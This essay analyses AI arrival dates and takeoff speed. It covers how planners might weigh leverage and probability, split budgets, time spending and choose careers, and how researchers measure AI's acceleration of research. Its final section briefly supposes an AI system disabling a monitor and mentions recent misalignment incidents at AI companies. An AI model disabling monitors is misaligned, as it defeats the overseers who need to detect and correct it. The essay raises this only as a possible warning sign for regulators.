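For 2035 she lowers the US coup risk to 10%, partly because takeoff is probably slower. The following calculation is not in the note. If the 2027 risk were also 10%, as if takeoff were no faster than in 2035, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2027 would rise to 86.5%, and the 2027 future would be worth about 0.239 instead of 0.210. The 2035 future would then be worth 1.15 times as much as the 2027 future instead of 1.31 times, which removes about half of the later date's advantage.

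The calculation overstates the effect of speed, because Taylor also expects the world of 2035 to be better prepared in general, which would lower the coup risk even if takeoff were just as fast. But it does not adjust the other rows of the table, some of which speed also affects. The note does not give enough detail to separate all these effects.

MacAskill gives a US risk of 10% to 20%, depending on the year. Using 20% for 2027 and 10% for 2035 comes within a percentage point of his published factors. If he used those values, the same replacement lowers his ratio from 1.56 to about 1.40, so early arrival is still worse, but by less.

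Conversely, giving the 2035 scenario the 22% coup risk of 2027 represents a late but still fast takeoff. With Taylor's other figures unchanged, the 2035 future would then be worth about 1.19 times as much as the 2027 one. Much of the benefit of waiting in her estimates therefore depends on a later takeoff being slower.

### Advice for direct workers, funders and people improving the future

For work to prevent a takeover, Forethought considers both how much someone could reduce the risk at each date and how valuable the future they would protect is. Lowering the risk by one percentage point if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 would do as much good as lowering it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or nearly 1.6 on MacAskill's.

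Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that standard, and advise them to focus on early arrival. There would be little time to train anyone else, so skilled people would be scarcer than money. As a rough check, on the logistic curve, leverage rises by 56% when early arrival lowers the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 50%. The lower value of the 2027 future cuts that gain to about 20% on Taylor's figures and to nothing on MacAskill's. Direct workers therefore need some further reason to favor 2027, such as the small number of people who could do the work.

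Funders have more reason to aim at a date closer to 2035. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that useful projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars before 2027 ends. With more time, funders can increase spending gradually, start organizations and train researchers. A slower takeoff might also let them pay for many AI systems to do research. Once AI can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as the budget allows, without recruiting each one.

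Resources can also grow in the meantime. Taylor and MacAskill say that the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and they think it could keep up a similar pace for another 10 or 20 years. At those rates, its resources would be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about 6 to 56 times as large by 2045, so a generous growth rate can quickly dominate the comparison. They acknowledge that the movement could instead fade, change its values or lose its money.

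For people trying to make the future better if takeover is avoided, the tentative advice is to focus on long timelines, such as 2045, mainly because survival is more likely in them. More research by then might also reveal better opportunities, especially since people have only recently begun to analyze dangers such as AI-enabled coups in depth. But unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, might get less attention as AI safety specialists lose influence over the leading projects.

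All of this advice concerns leverage, which planners still have to multiply by the likelihood of each scenario. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should aim at 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, or 1.3 times as much on MacAskill's. A funder might well manage that, but an experienced researcher probably couldn't.

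The probability of each arrival date matters even more for work on improving the future. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% in the 2027 scenario, it can be at most twice as high in the 2045 scenario. Someone who thinks 2027 is more than twice as likely as 2045 would therefore need a reason beyond better odds of avoiding takeover to aim at 2045, such as more room for improvement at the later date. A pessimist who puts the chance of avoiding takeover in 2027 at 5% has a much stronger reason to focus on later scenarios.

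The note is also nearly a year old. It came out almost two years before the end of 2027, and about one year now remains. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher within that year, which would be close to the full automation of AI research. This makes the 2027 scenario more likely than it seemed to many forecasters in January, but leaves people less time to influence it. People already working at AI companies or in key government posts lose the least influence, while someone who would first need a year of training loses nearly all of it.

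### How easily the ranking could change

Taylor and MacAskill initially thought the future would probably be most valuable with late arrival, because worlds with early arrival seemed so chaotic. The exercise made them much less sure, mostly because they had underestimated how a greater chance of Chinese dominance would affect the later dates. They warn that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have rated the 2027 future highest. They consider the numbers less important than their general point that planners must account for the value of the future as well as the risk of takeover.

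Taylor calls her figures for values and for reflection guesses that she can't fully explain, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If neither factor changed between 2027 and 2035, the 2035 future would be only about 4% more valuable than the 2027 one in Taylor's estimates and 6% in MacAskill's. If Taylor's US coup risk were also 10% at both dates, the 2027 future would be about 9% more valuable than the 2035 one.

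One commenter on the note questioned the assumption that authoritarian countries would control more of the future if AI arrived later. The commenter asked whether Taylor and MacAskill thought the United States had just been lucky so far, and complained that they had barely explained such an important premise. They do argue that China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and that a late takeoff may depend more on building chip factories, which China might do faster.

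AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI starts rapidly improving itself only in the 2030s. It predicts that China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its chip sanctions poorly. Strong enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) adds that the export controls themselves may have encouraged China to build a chip industry, which would have had 13 years to improve by 2035.

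None of this shows that Chinese leadership in 2045 is as likely as American leadership. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, and that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries rather than to reach AGI. A gap of months today is weak evidence of who will lead in two decades, so the equal odds for 2045 remain a guess.

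If the commenter is right, later dates become more attractive. Suppose the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage in 2045 is 10% instead of Taylor's 50%, and the American chance rises by the same amount. With her other figures unchanged, the 2045 future is worth about 0.19 instead of 0.157. The 2035 future would still be worth nearly one and a half times as much. However, Taylor and MacAskill also assume a stronger China at later dates in some of their other factors, so the true gap would probably be smaller.

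How much Chinese leadership lowers the value of the future also depends on what people value. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts that individuals would have fairly high welfare in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, but argues that this future would miss most of the possible value because the best futures may need moral ideas that authoritarian states rarely produce. Under Taylor and MacAskill's assumption that nearly all value comes from near-best futures, such a world would be worth very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live well would have less reason to lower their estimate of the 2045 scenario's value.

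In another reply to *Broad Timelines*, a commenter argued that many people already study problems other than alignment as if there were plenty of time, and that almost none of the resulting reports explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived soon. The best answer the commenter had found was to pause AI development. If most of the people working on coups, public reasoning and the choice of values followed the advice to aim work on improving the future at 2045, there would be few plans for those problems in an early, fast takeoff. Yet Taylor's own estimate of coup risk is highest in that scenario.

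## Dividing effort across scenarios when projects take years

Plans for an early, fast takeoff help only if someone can carry them out in time, and money or staff committed to a slow project can't go to a quick one.

### How a slow takeoff gives late projects a second chance

Suppose a government starts a four-year project today, such as training a corps of AI inspectors, and takeoff begins in three years. The inspectors aren't ready when it starts. If takeoff lasts three years, they finish training a year into it and have two years to do their work. If takeoff lasts six months, it ends half a year before they finish. In general:

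time to use a project = time until takeoff + length of takeoff − lead time

Lead time is how long the project takes from its start to its first use. For a four-year project:

| Takeoff begins in | Takeoff lasts six months | Takeoff lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 years too late | 1 year to use it |
| 3 years | 0.5 years too late | 2 years to use it |
| 6 years | 2.5 years to use it | 5 years to use it |

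A project that isn't ready when takeoff starts can therefore still be finished in time if takeoff is slow. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff often removes that chance, because takeoff is more likely to be short in the worlds where the project isn't ready. Suppose the inspectors come too late only if takeoff is both early and fast. In the invented two-by-two table, where early arrival has a 40% chance, the link lowers the share of early worlds with a slow takeoff from 60% to 30%. This raises the project's chance of failure from 16% to 28%.

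The link between early arrival and fast takeoff makes no difference to some projects. A six-month project would be ready in nearly every world. Some agreements are possible only before one rival pulls ahead, and such an agreement is useless in every early world, however long takeoff lasts. It therefore fails 40% of the time with or without the link. The link matters for projects that, if AI arrives early, would finish in time to do some good during a slow takeoff but not a fast one.

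AI might also help people finish a late project. In the example, one year of work remains when takeoff begins, so people who could work more than twice as fast with AI's help would finish before a six-month takeoff ended. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can give it to AI systems that do alignment research. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. This is a good reason to start some long research projects, but it applies much less to inspectors, who need legal powers and practical experience as well as knowledge. In a six-month takeoff, people would also have little time to check the AI's work on their agenda.

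### Splitting a fixed budget

To see how the link affects the division of a budget, suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million. If scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and leverage *Lᵢ*, and receives effort *xᵢ*, the expected benefit across all scenarios is:

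Σ *pᵢLᵢ* ln *xᵢ*

One more unit of effort on scenario *i* adds *pᵢLᵢ*/*xᵢ* in expected value, where *pᵢ* is the scenario's probability, *Lᵢ* is its leverage and *xᵢ* is the effort it already receives. Planners get the most from their total effort when this figure is equal for every scenario, since otherwise they could gain by moving effort from one to another. Each scenario's share of the effort should therefore be proportional to its probability times its leverage, with leverage compared at equal levels of effort.

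With the link, the early-and-fast case has a 28% chance. If its leverage is 1.5 times that of the other three cases, its weight is 28 × 1.5 = 42, against 72 for the others together, and its share is 42/114, or 37%. Other values of leverage give other shares:

| Leverage of the early-and-fast case, relative to the others | Share if date and speed are independent | Share if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
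| Half | 9% | 16% |
| Equal | 16% | 28% |
| 1.5 times | 22% | 37% |
| 3 times | 36% | 54% |

Uncertainty about leverage matters at least as much here as uncertainty about the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. A planner who is sure of the link but can't say whether leverage in the early, fast scenario is half or three times that in the other scenarios could defend giving it anything from 16% to 54% of total effort.

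Moderate mistakes do little harm when returns are logarithmic. Suppose the link is real and the true leverage is 1.5. A planner who ignored the link would give the early-and-fast case 22% instead of 37% and divide the rest accordingly. This would do as much damage as cutting the whole budget by about 12%. A planner who accepted the link but thought leverage was only half would lose about the same amount.

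These shares apply to everyone's combined effort. If others already devote more than 37% of the total to early, fast scenarios, a new funder should put money into other scenarios until that share falls to 37%.

Much work serves several scenarios, and planners should add up the weights of all the scenarios it helps. With a leverage of 1.5, a measure useful in any fast takeoff, early or late, has a combined weight of 44% without the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, and 47% with it. The link matters mainly for work that helps only when takeoff is both early and fast, so someone unsure whether the link exists has a reason to prefer work that depends on speed alone or on date alone.

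Logarithmic returns are also a poor assumption when a project needs a minimum amount of money or staff to work at all. If an inspection system needs half the budget, giving it 37% achieves nothing. Planners facing such thresholds should fully fund fewer projects, even if that leaves some scenarios uncovered.

### Which work to do first

The budget calculation treats all effort as spent at once. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considers which kinds of work should come first when the effort will take decades. He starts with what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong danger, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. This is a reason to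 do specific research late.

Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a mistaken direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organization benefit every later year of work. Recruiting people or raising money can produce far more labor than it uses, and Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well yield a hundred hours later. He found it plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

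Ord also described serial depth, meaning that some work has stages that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding people at the last minute doesn't help much with such work. He was least sure of this factor and didn't know how many years ahead it required people to start. Serial depth matters more if takeoff is fast, because governments that suddenly take AI seriously may have plenty of money but only months to spend it on a sequence of steps that takes years.

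When Ord wrote the essay, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He recommended putting more into growth and direction over the following decade, which has now passed, and more into specific research after that. By his reasoning, anyone who expects AGI within a few years should have moved towards direct work, but someone with a median of 2038, as Ord has now, still has reason to work on growth and direction too.

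Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on a related question. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work people do on it. An extra unit of work is then worth one divided by that total. AI that arrives soon leaves less time for work, so each unit aimed at early arrival is worth more:

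value of early-arrival work ÷ value of later-arrival work = *P* × *R* × *W*

*P* is how likely early arrival is compared with later arrival. *R* is how relevant today's work would be to early arrival compared with later arrival. *W* is how many times more work people would do on the problem in total if AI came later.

Cotton-Barratt defined early arrival as within the next 20 years and later arrival as within the 50 years after that, and collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for *P*, 1.5 for *R* and 10 for *W*, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but work aimed at it was about three times as valuable.

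Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work today attracts more work, so a 1% increase now leaves the total 1% higher permanently. The benefit of a boost then depends on how much work people have already done, not on when AI arrives. The median estimate was that three times as much past work had gone into later arrival as into early arrival. Work on early arrival was therefore 0.66 times as valuable as work on later arrival (0.22 × 3), which makes work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between his two models and took them as weak support for more work on early arrival.

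The estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the conclusion depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

His models leave out takeoff speed, but it is easy to add. If people would do half of all the work on early arrival during a slow takeoff, a fast takeoff halves the total and doubles the value of each unit of work done beforehand. On the logistic curve, by contrast, losing the later work makes each unit less valuable if the chance of success is below 50%.

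### The case for starting with early scenarios

Work on an early scenario has to be done before the early date, while work on a later scenario can continue after it. Suppose 100 researchers think takeoff is equally likely to begin in five years or in ten, and spend the first five years with half of them working on each scenario. The early scenario gets 250 person-years of work. If takeoff hasn't begun by then, all 100 turn to the later scenario, which ends up with 250 + 500 = 750. To give both scenarios the same total, all 100 would have to work on the early one for the first five years.

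With logarithmic returns and two scenarios, the best share of present effort for the early one is:

share now = *w* × (1 + future work ÷ present work)

Here *w* is the early scenario's share of the total weight, where weight is probability times leverage. If *w* is 30% and people will do as much work in the second period as in the first, 60% of present effort should go to the early scenario. If the workforce doubles in the second period, the figure is 90%. With equal work in both periods, the 37% in the budget example becomes 74% of present effort for the early-and-fast case. This figure is somewhat too high, because in an early world with a slow takeoff the extra work would have to come during takeoff.

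Proponents of starting with early scenarios also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. People who prepare for early arrival can still turn to longer projects as evidence comes in, but those who prepare for late arrival first can't get the lost years back. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff strengthens this argument a little. If the early years pass without a takeoff, the chance of a fast one falls from 40% to 20% in the invented example, so people who switch then will probably have more time during takeoff as well as before it.

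Both arguments assume that work on later scenarios can wait. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that delaying some of it has drawbacks, because it is often useful to start early on strategies meant for long timelines. How much is lost by waiting depends on how long the work takes. If takeoff will begin in 2038, a three-year project can wait until 2035, but a ten-year effort to build a research field must start by 2028. Someone who spends the next five years entirely on early scenarios could still complete the three-year project but would be too late to start the ten-year one. A sensible rule is to delay work for late scenarios when it is quick, and to start now on the few slow projects that would be most valuable.

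### How quickly to spend money

Money is easier to save than labor because a funder can invest what it doesn't spend this year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder buys research or influence over AI developers and invests the rest. Both purchases have diminishing returns, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the funder becomes better prepared. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

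| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

All of these figures are higher than the rate at which Cook and Corlouer thought funders were actually spending, which was at most 3%. Earlier arrival always calls for faster spending, but the effect of difficulty depends on the arrival date. If safety is hard and AGI is near, the funder must spend quickly because there is no later chance. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, the funder saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, because spending now would leave the world on the flat part.

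Cook and Corlouer also model a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI arrives when everyone knows it is close. A six-month alarm, in which the funder spends 10% of its money, improves the result by 36% compared with no alarm. A one-year alarm, in which it spends 20%, improves it by 56%. A slow takeoff would probably provide a longer alarm, so these figures give some idea of what people lose when takeoff is fast, although an alarm isn't the same as a takeoff. To Cook and Corlouer's surprise, the alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so expecting a warning isn't necessarily a reason to hold money back.

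They also considered "wagers," in which a funder spends as if AGI will arrive earlier or later than it expects. Wagering on late arrival while expecting AGI soon was rarely best. It made sense only if the chance of success was very low now and a few more decades of preparation could raise it steeply. Wagering on early arrival made sense if research couldn't replace influence and influence was fading or becoming expensive. Cook guessed that influence loses half its value in about three years, partly because the companies that funders know well may lose their lead.

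Cook and Corlouer's model needs about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model also leaves out research by people outside the funder's control, an omission that matters most if AGI is far off. Saving also carries the risk that the money will be lost before it is spent. Cook and Corlouer estimated that people in effective altruism had about $32 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month.

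*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) examines how much a funder loses by being wrong about the date. A funder that went from near certainty in a 2039 median to near certainty in a 2027 one, and changed its spending to match, improved the result by 40%. The opposite correction improved it by 20%. Changing the probability of the early date by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and even moving it from 40% to 60% made little, so funders who already take both dates seriously would gain little from refining their forecasts.

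### A choice between a degree and a job

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, from a newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies similar reasoning to one person's career. Someone could take a job in AI policy in January 2027, or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. If they plan around a median date for advanced AI, the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of work at the normal rate equal five years at 1.4 times that rate.

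Multiplier proposes asking instead when people will make the most important decisions. Some come before AI reaches a milestone and others after it, as people decide what to do with the new systems. Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough division in which only 15% of the important decisions come before 2029. The post then weights each period by leverage, using three times the normal level before 2029 and a third of the normal level after 2036.

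| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The degree is slightly better on the unweighted shares, because the student gives up 15 points of impact before 2029 and gains 18 (40% of the next 45 points). The job is clearly better on the weighted shares, because the student would give up 44 points to gain about 17.

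The post says its leverage figures may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 staff survey about a slightly different question. But the answer changes if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times its later level, because 15 × 1.2 = 18. Taylor's figures gave early work on preventing takeover about that advantage, before counting the shortage of people able to do it. The job therefore looks better for someone who can already do useful work, but anyone who can't do much without the degree seems better off getting it.

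A fast takeoff also shortens the period in which the decisions are made. If takeoff begins in 2028 and lasts five years, the student graduates in time for most of them, but if it lasts six months, the student may miss nearly all of them. Because early arrival and fast takeoff are linked, a student who misses the start is more likely to miss the rest too.

### How much a slow project loses to early arrival

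In *Broad Timelines*, Ord replies to people who think slow projects are no longer worth starting. He estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real impact. At the time, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Founding an organization, building a research field and rising through a government department are similar. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

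Ord develops the argument in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He says that losing 20% of a slow project's value hardly matters if the project would have ten times the impact of the best quick one. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that even a 50% loss would be small compared with the differences between projects, and Ord agreed. A project that loses half its value is still the better choice if it was more than twice as good as the alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AI.

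How much value a project loses depends on the deadline it has to meet. Ord's deadline is the arrival of AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science, which would probably happen well into takeoff. In the two-by-two example, the four-year project loses 16% of its value if arrival date and takeoff speed are independent and 28% if they are linked, but 40% if it has to be ready before takeoff begins.

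The choice between quick and slow projects also depends on leverage. A slow project gives up the good a quick one would do in early worlds, and it gives up more if work has more leverage there. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before the slow project is finished, and work does three times as much good in those worlds, the slow project loses 0.6 out of a possible 1.4, or 43%. To match the quick project overall, it would have to do 1.75 times as much good in the remaining worlds, compared with 1.25 times if leverage were equal. Ord agreed with most of Greenblatt's arguments about leverage when Wiblin put them to him, and admitted that he might have focused too much on the chance of a project coming too late.

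The November 2026 forecasts make the loss much larger for anyone who accepts them. A 65% chance of expert-dominating AI before 2028 would leave a five-year project with at most 35% of its value, so it would have to be nearly three times as good as a quick one. This holds even if work has no extra leverage in worlds where AI arrives early. Some five-year projects would still be good enough, but many fewer than without these forecasts.

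Ord thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if advanced AI arrived before they finished. An author whose finished manuscript was still at the printers would feel foolish. But that feeling is a poor guide to whether starting the book was a good decision, because the choice that avoids the worst disappointment may not be the one that does the most good.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking foolish discouraged people from preparing for early arrival. Few would spend 20 years preparing for something that had perhaps a 1% chance of happening, because in the other 99% of cases the work would look like a waste. This fear therefore discourages planners from preparing for whichever scenario the people around them find less likely.

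### Specializing within a portfolio

Ord wants the community as a whole to cover the plausible dates for AGI, with individuals specializing in what they are well placed to do rather than each preparing for every date. He thinks Greenblatt is right to continue his work on near-term risk, while a civil servant with a 50% chance of reaching a senior AI role by 2035 may be right to keep climbing. He also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is looking for fundamentally different alignment methods that could offer stronger guarantees. These might not be ready if AGI comes next year, but they would be very valuable if governments later agreed to a delay and needed a safer approach.

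Diminishing returns apply mainly to the field as a whole, since one person's work hardly changes the total. Suppose one researcher can produce ten units of work on early arrival or four on late arrival in a year, and another can produce three or nine. Together they produce 6.5 units on each scenario if both divide their time equally, but ten on early arrival and nine on late arrival if each specializes.

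Dividing effort across scenarios works only if people know roughly what others are doing. Ord suspects that specialists in AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, but he says he can't be sure without seeing everyone's work. Multiplier tentatively suggests that the field's present division of effort may not be far from the one its leverage-weighted shares imply.

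Hedging against an early, fast takeoff means giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify while still preparing for other cases, whereas betting on it means neglecting them. In the budget example with a leverage of 1.5, the scenario has a 28% chance and should get 37% of all effort. Giving it 50%, and dividing the rest in proportion, is as bad as losing 3% of the budget. Giving it 90% is as bad as losing 57%, and giving it only 10%, a bet in the opposite direction, is as bad as losing 23%.

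Ord compares the problem to preparing a town for a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. If the mayor prepares only for an early eruption, the town never builds the earthworks that could divert the lava, and if he prepares only for a late one, it has no way to get people out next year. The evacuation plan should come first because it is quick and could be needed soon. But if the earthworks take eight years, the town can't wait a few years to see whether the volcano erupts early before it starts digging.

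## Warning signs and preparations that would work in a short takeoff

How long people can safely delay a preparation depends on how much warning they will get. Measuring AI's current abilities, or how much it speeds up researchers' work, helps estimate when takeoff will start. Measuring how fast these are increasing helps estimate how long takeoff might last. Several groups published such measurements in 2026, and their results differ widely.

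### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic asks its staff how much AI speeds up their work. AI Futures Project's August revision reports that the staff's estimates of their coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. In an experiment, METR randomly decided for each task whether a software developer could use AI, and found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this figure is too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

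The survey figure is probably too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the speed-up from output instead of opinion. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

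The disagreement affects the estimated arrival date of an Automated Coder. A simple version of AI Futures Project's method assumes that the part of the coding speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals, and calculates when the total will reach about 20 times, which would roughly correspond to an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2 times and a doubling time of five months. The table applies the same arithmetic to other values.

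| Coding speed-up now | Months to 20 times, doubling every 5 months | Every 3.5 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 33 | 23 | 13 |
| 2 times | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 times | 13 | 9 | 5 |

METR's experiment measures only the level of the gain, so it is evidence about the arrival date but not takeoff speed. The surveys are evidence about both, and may be more reliable about the gain's growth than its level. The reported multiplier rose from 1.25 to 4, so the gain, which is the part above 1, grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. If staff had always reported twice the true gain, the growth rate would be the same. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model behind the later answers, was ahead of the usual trend. The surveys would still overstate growth if staff exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic.

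A newer study design compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is mainly evidence about takeoff speed, since it measures how much the help from AI has grown. The study was a pilot with a single task, whose score was easy to measure.

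METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), used much better access. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main estimate was that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

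This result is evidence about both the arrival date of advanced AI and the speed of takeoff, but outsiders could have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The scores of unreleased models rule this out. The result also surprised well-informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

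### How much of the research AI can do

Another approach is to measure how much AI research AI does. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Its model Claude then studied how people and AI did the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy.

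The share of research that AI leads is evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, and the growth of that share is evidence about how fast takeoff will be. The 26% figure does not show that AI research has passed the start of takeoff on Davidson's measure, which is when AI could automate 20% of the tasks, because AI that leads a task under human supervision has not fully automated it. The rise may also exaggerate how fast Claude's abilities grew. By August, more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, so AI may have been close to leading many tasks, and a modest improvement could have let it lead them all at about the same time. Claude's ratings of its own contribution could also be wrong. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the figures anyway, and Mowshowitz quotes his result that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027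 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project's comparison of events with its *AI 2027* scenario mostly concerns the arrival date. By August, progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures included and how the group averaged them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Applying the same percentage to takeoff assumes that whatever has slowed progress so far will slow later stages equally, and nobody has evidence for that yet. The answer also depends heavily on what is measured. Mowshowitz reads METR's November findings as putting research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario.

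### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original measure of task length took people eight hours or less. Once AI completes nearly all of them, the results no longer show the limit of what it can do, and METR has to build longer tasks.

Someone then has to time people doing the tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, a test would need 256-hour tasks to keep up for one more year. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 25,600 hours, and each attempt would take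 more than six working weeks. In a fast takeoff, AI could become able to complete the tasks before the test was ready.

Besides being long, some research tasks are hard to score. A program can check whether code runs, but people have to judge whether a research plan was good, and sometimes the answer emerges only months later. In November, METR published its latest attempt to deal with this, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

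Other work suggests the same divide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The quickest and cheapest tests therefore cover the skills in which AI is improving fastest, and someone who relies on them may think full automation is closer than it is. If judgment starts to improve quickly, though, the people who need to know may find out late, because the tests that would show it are slow and few.

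### Warnings that come late or not at all

People often regulate a technology after it has caused limited harm. Ord points out that with cars and guns, people encountered weaker versions first and learned from manageable accidents. If AI made five years of progress in one year, the world could skip the intermediate failures that would otherwise lead to new rules or better safety methods. In a slow takeoff, a company might find an AI system disabling a monitor in 2029, lawmakers might respond in 2030, and stronger systems might arrive in 2032. In a fast takeoff, the stronger systems could arrive before anyone finished investigating the first incident.

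Companies have already responded to some small failures. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a recent wave of misalignment incidents. But the public may not notice such warnings. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's August revision, one commenter argued that governments and AI company employees took a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face seriously, while most of the public either never heard of it or dismissed it as hype. That is one person's impression, but it fits the group's own finding that public attention was its largest forecasting error. Accidents may therefore win less support for regulation than some forecasters expect.

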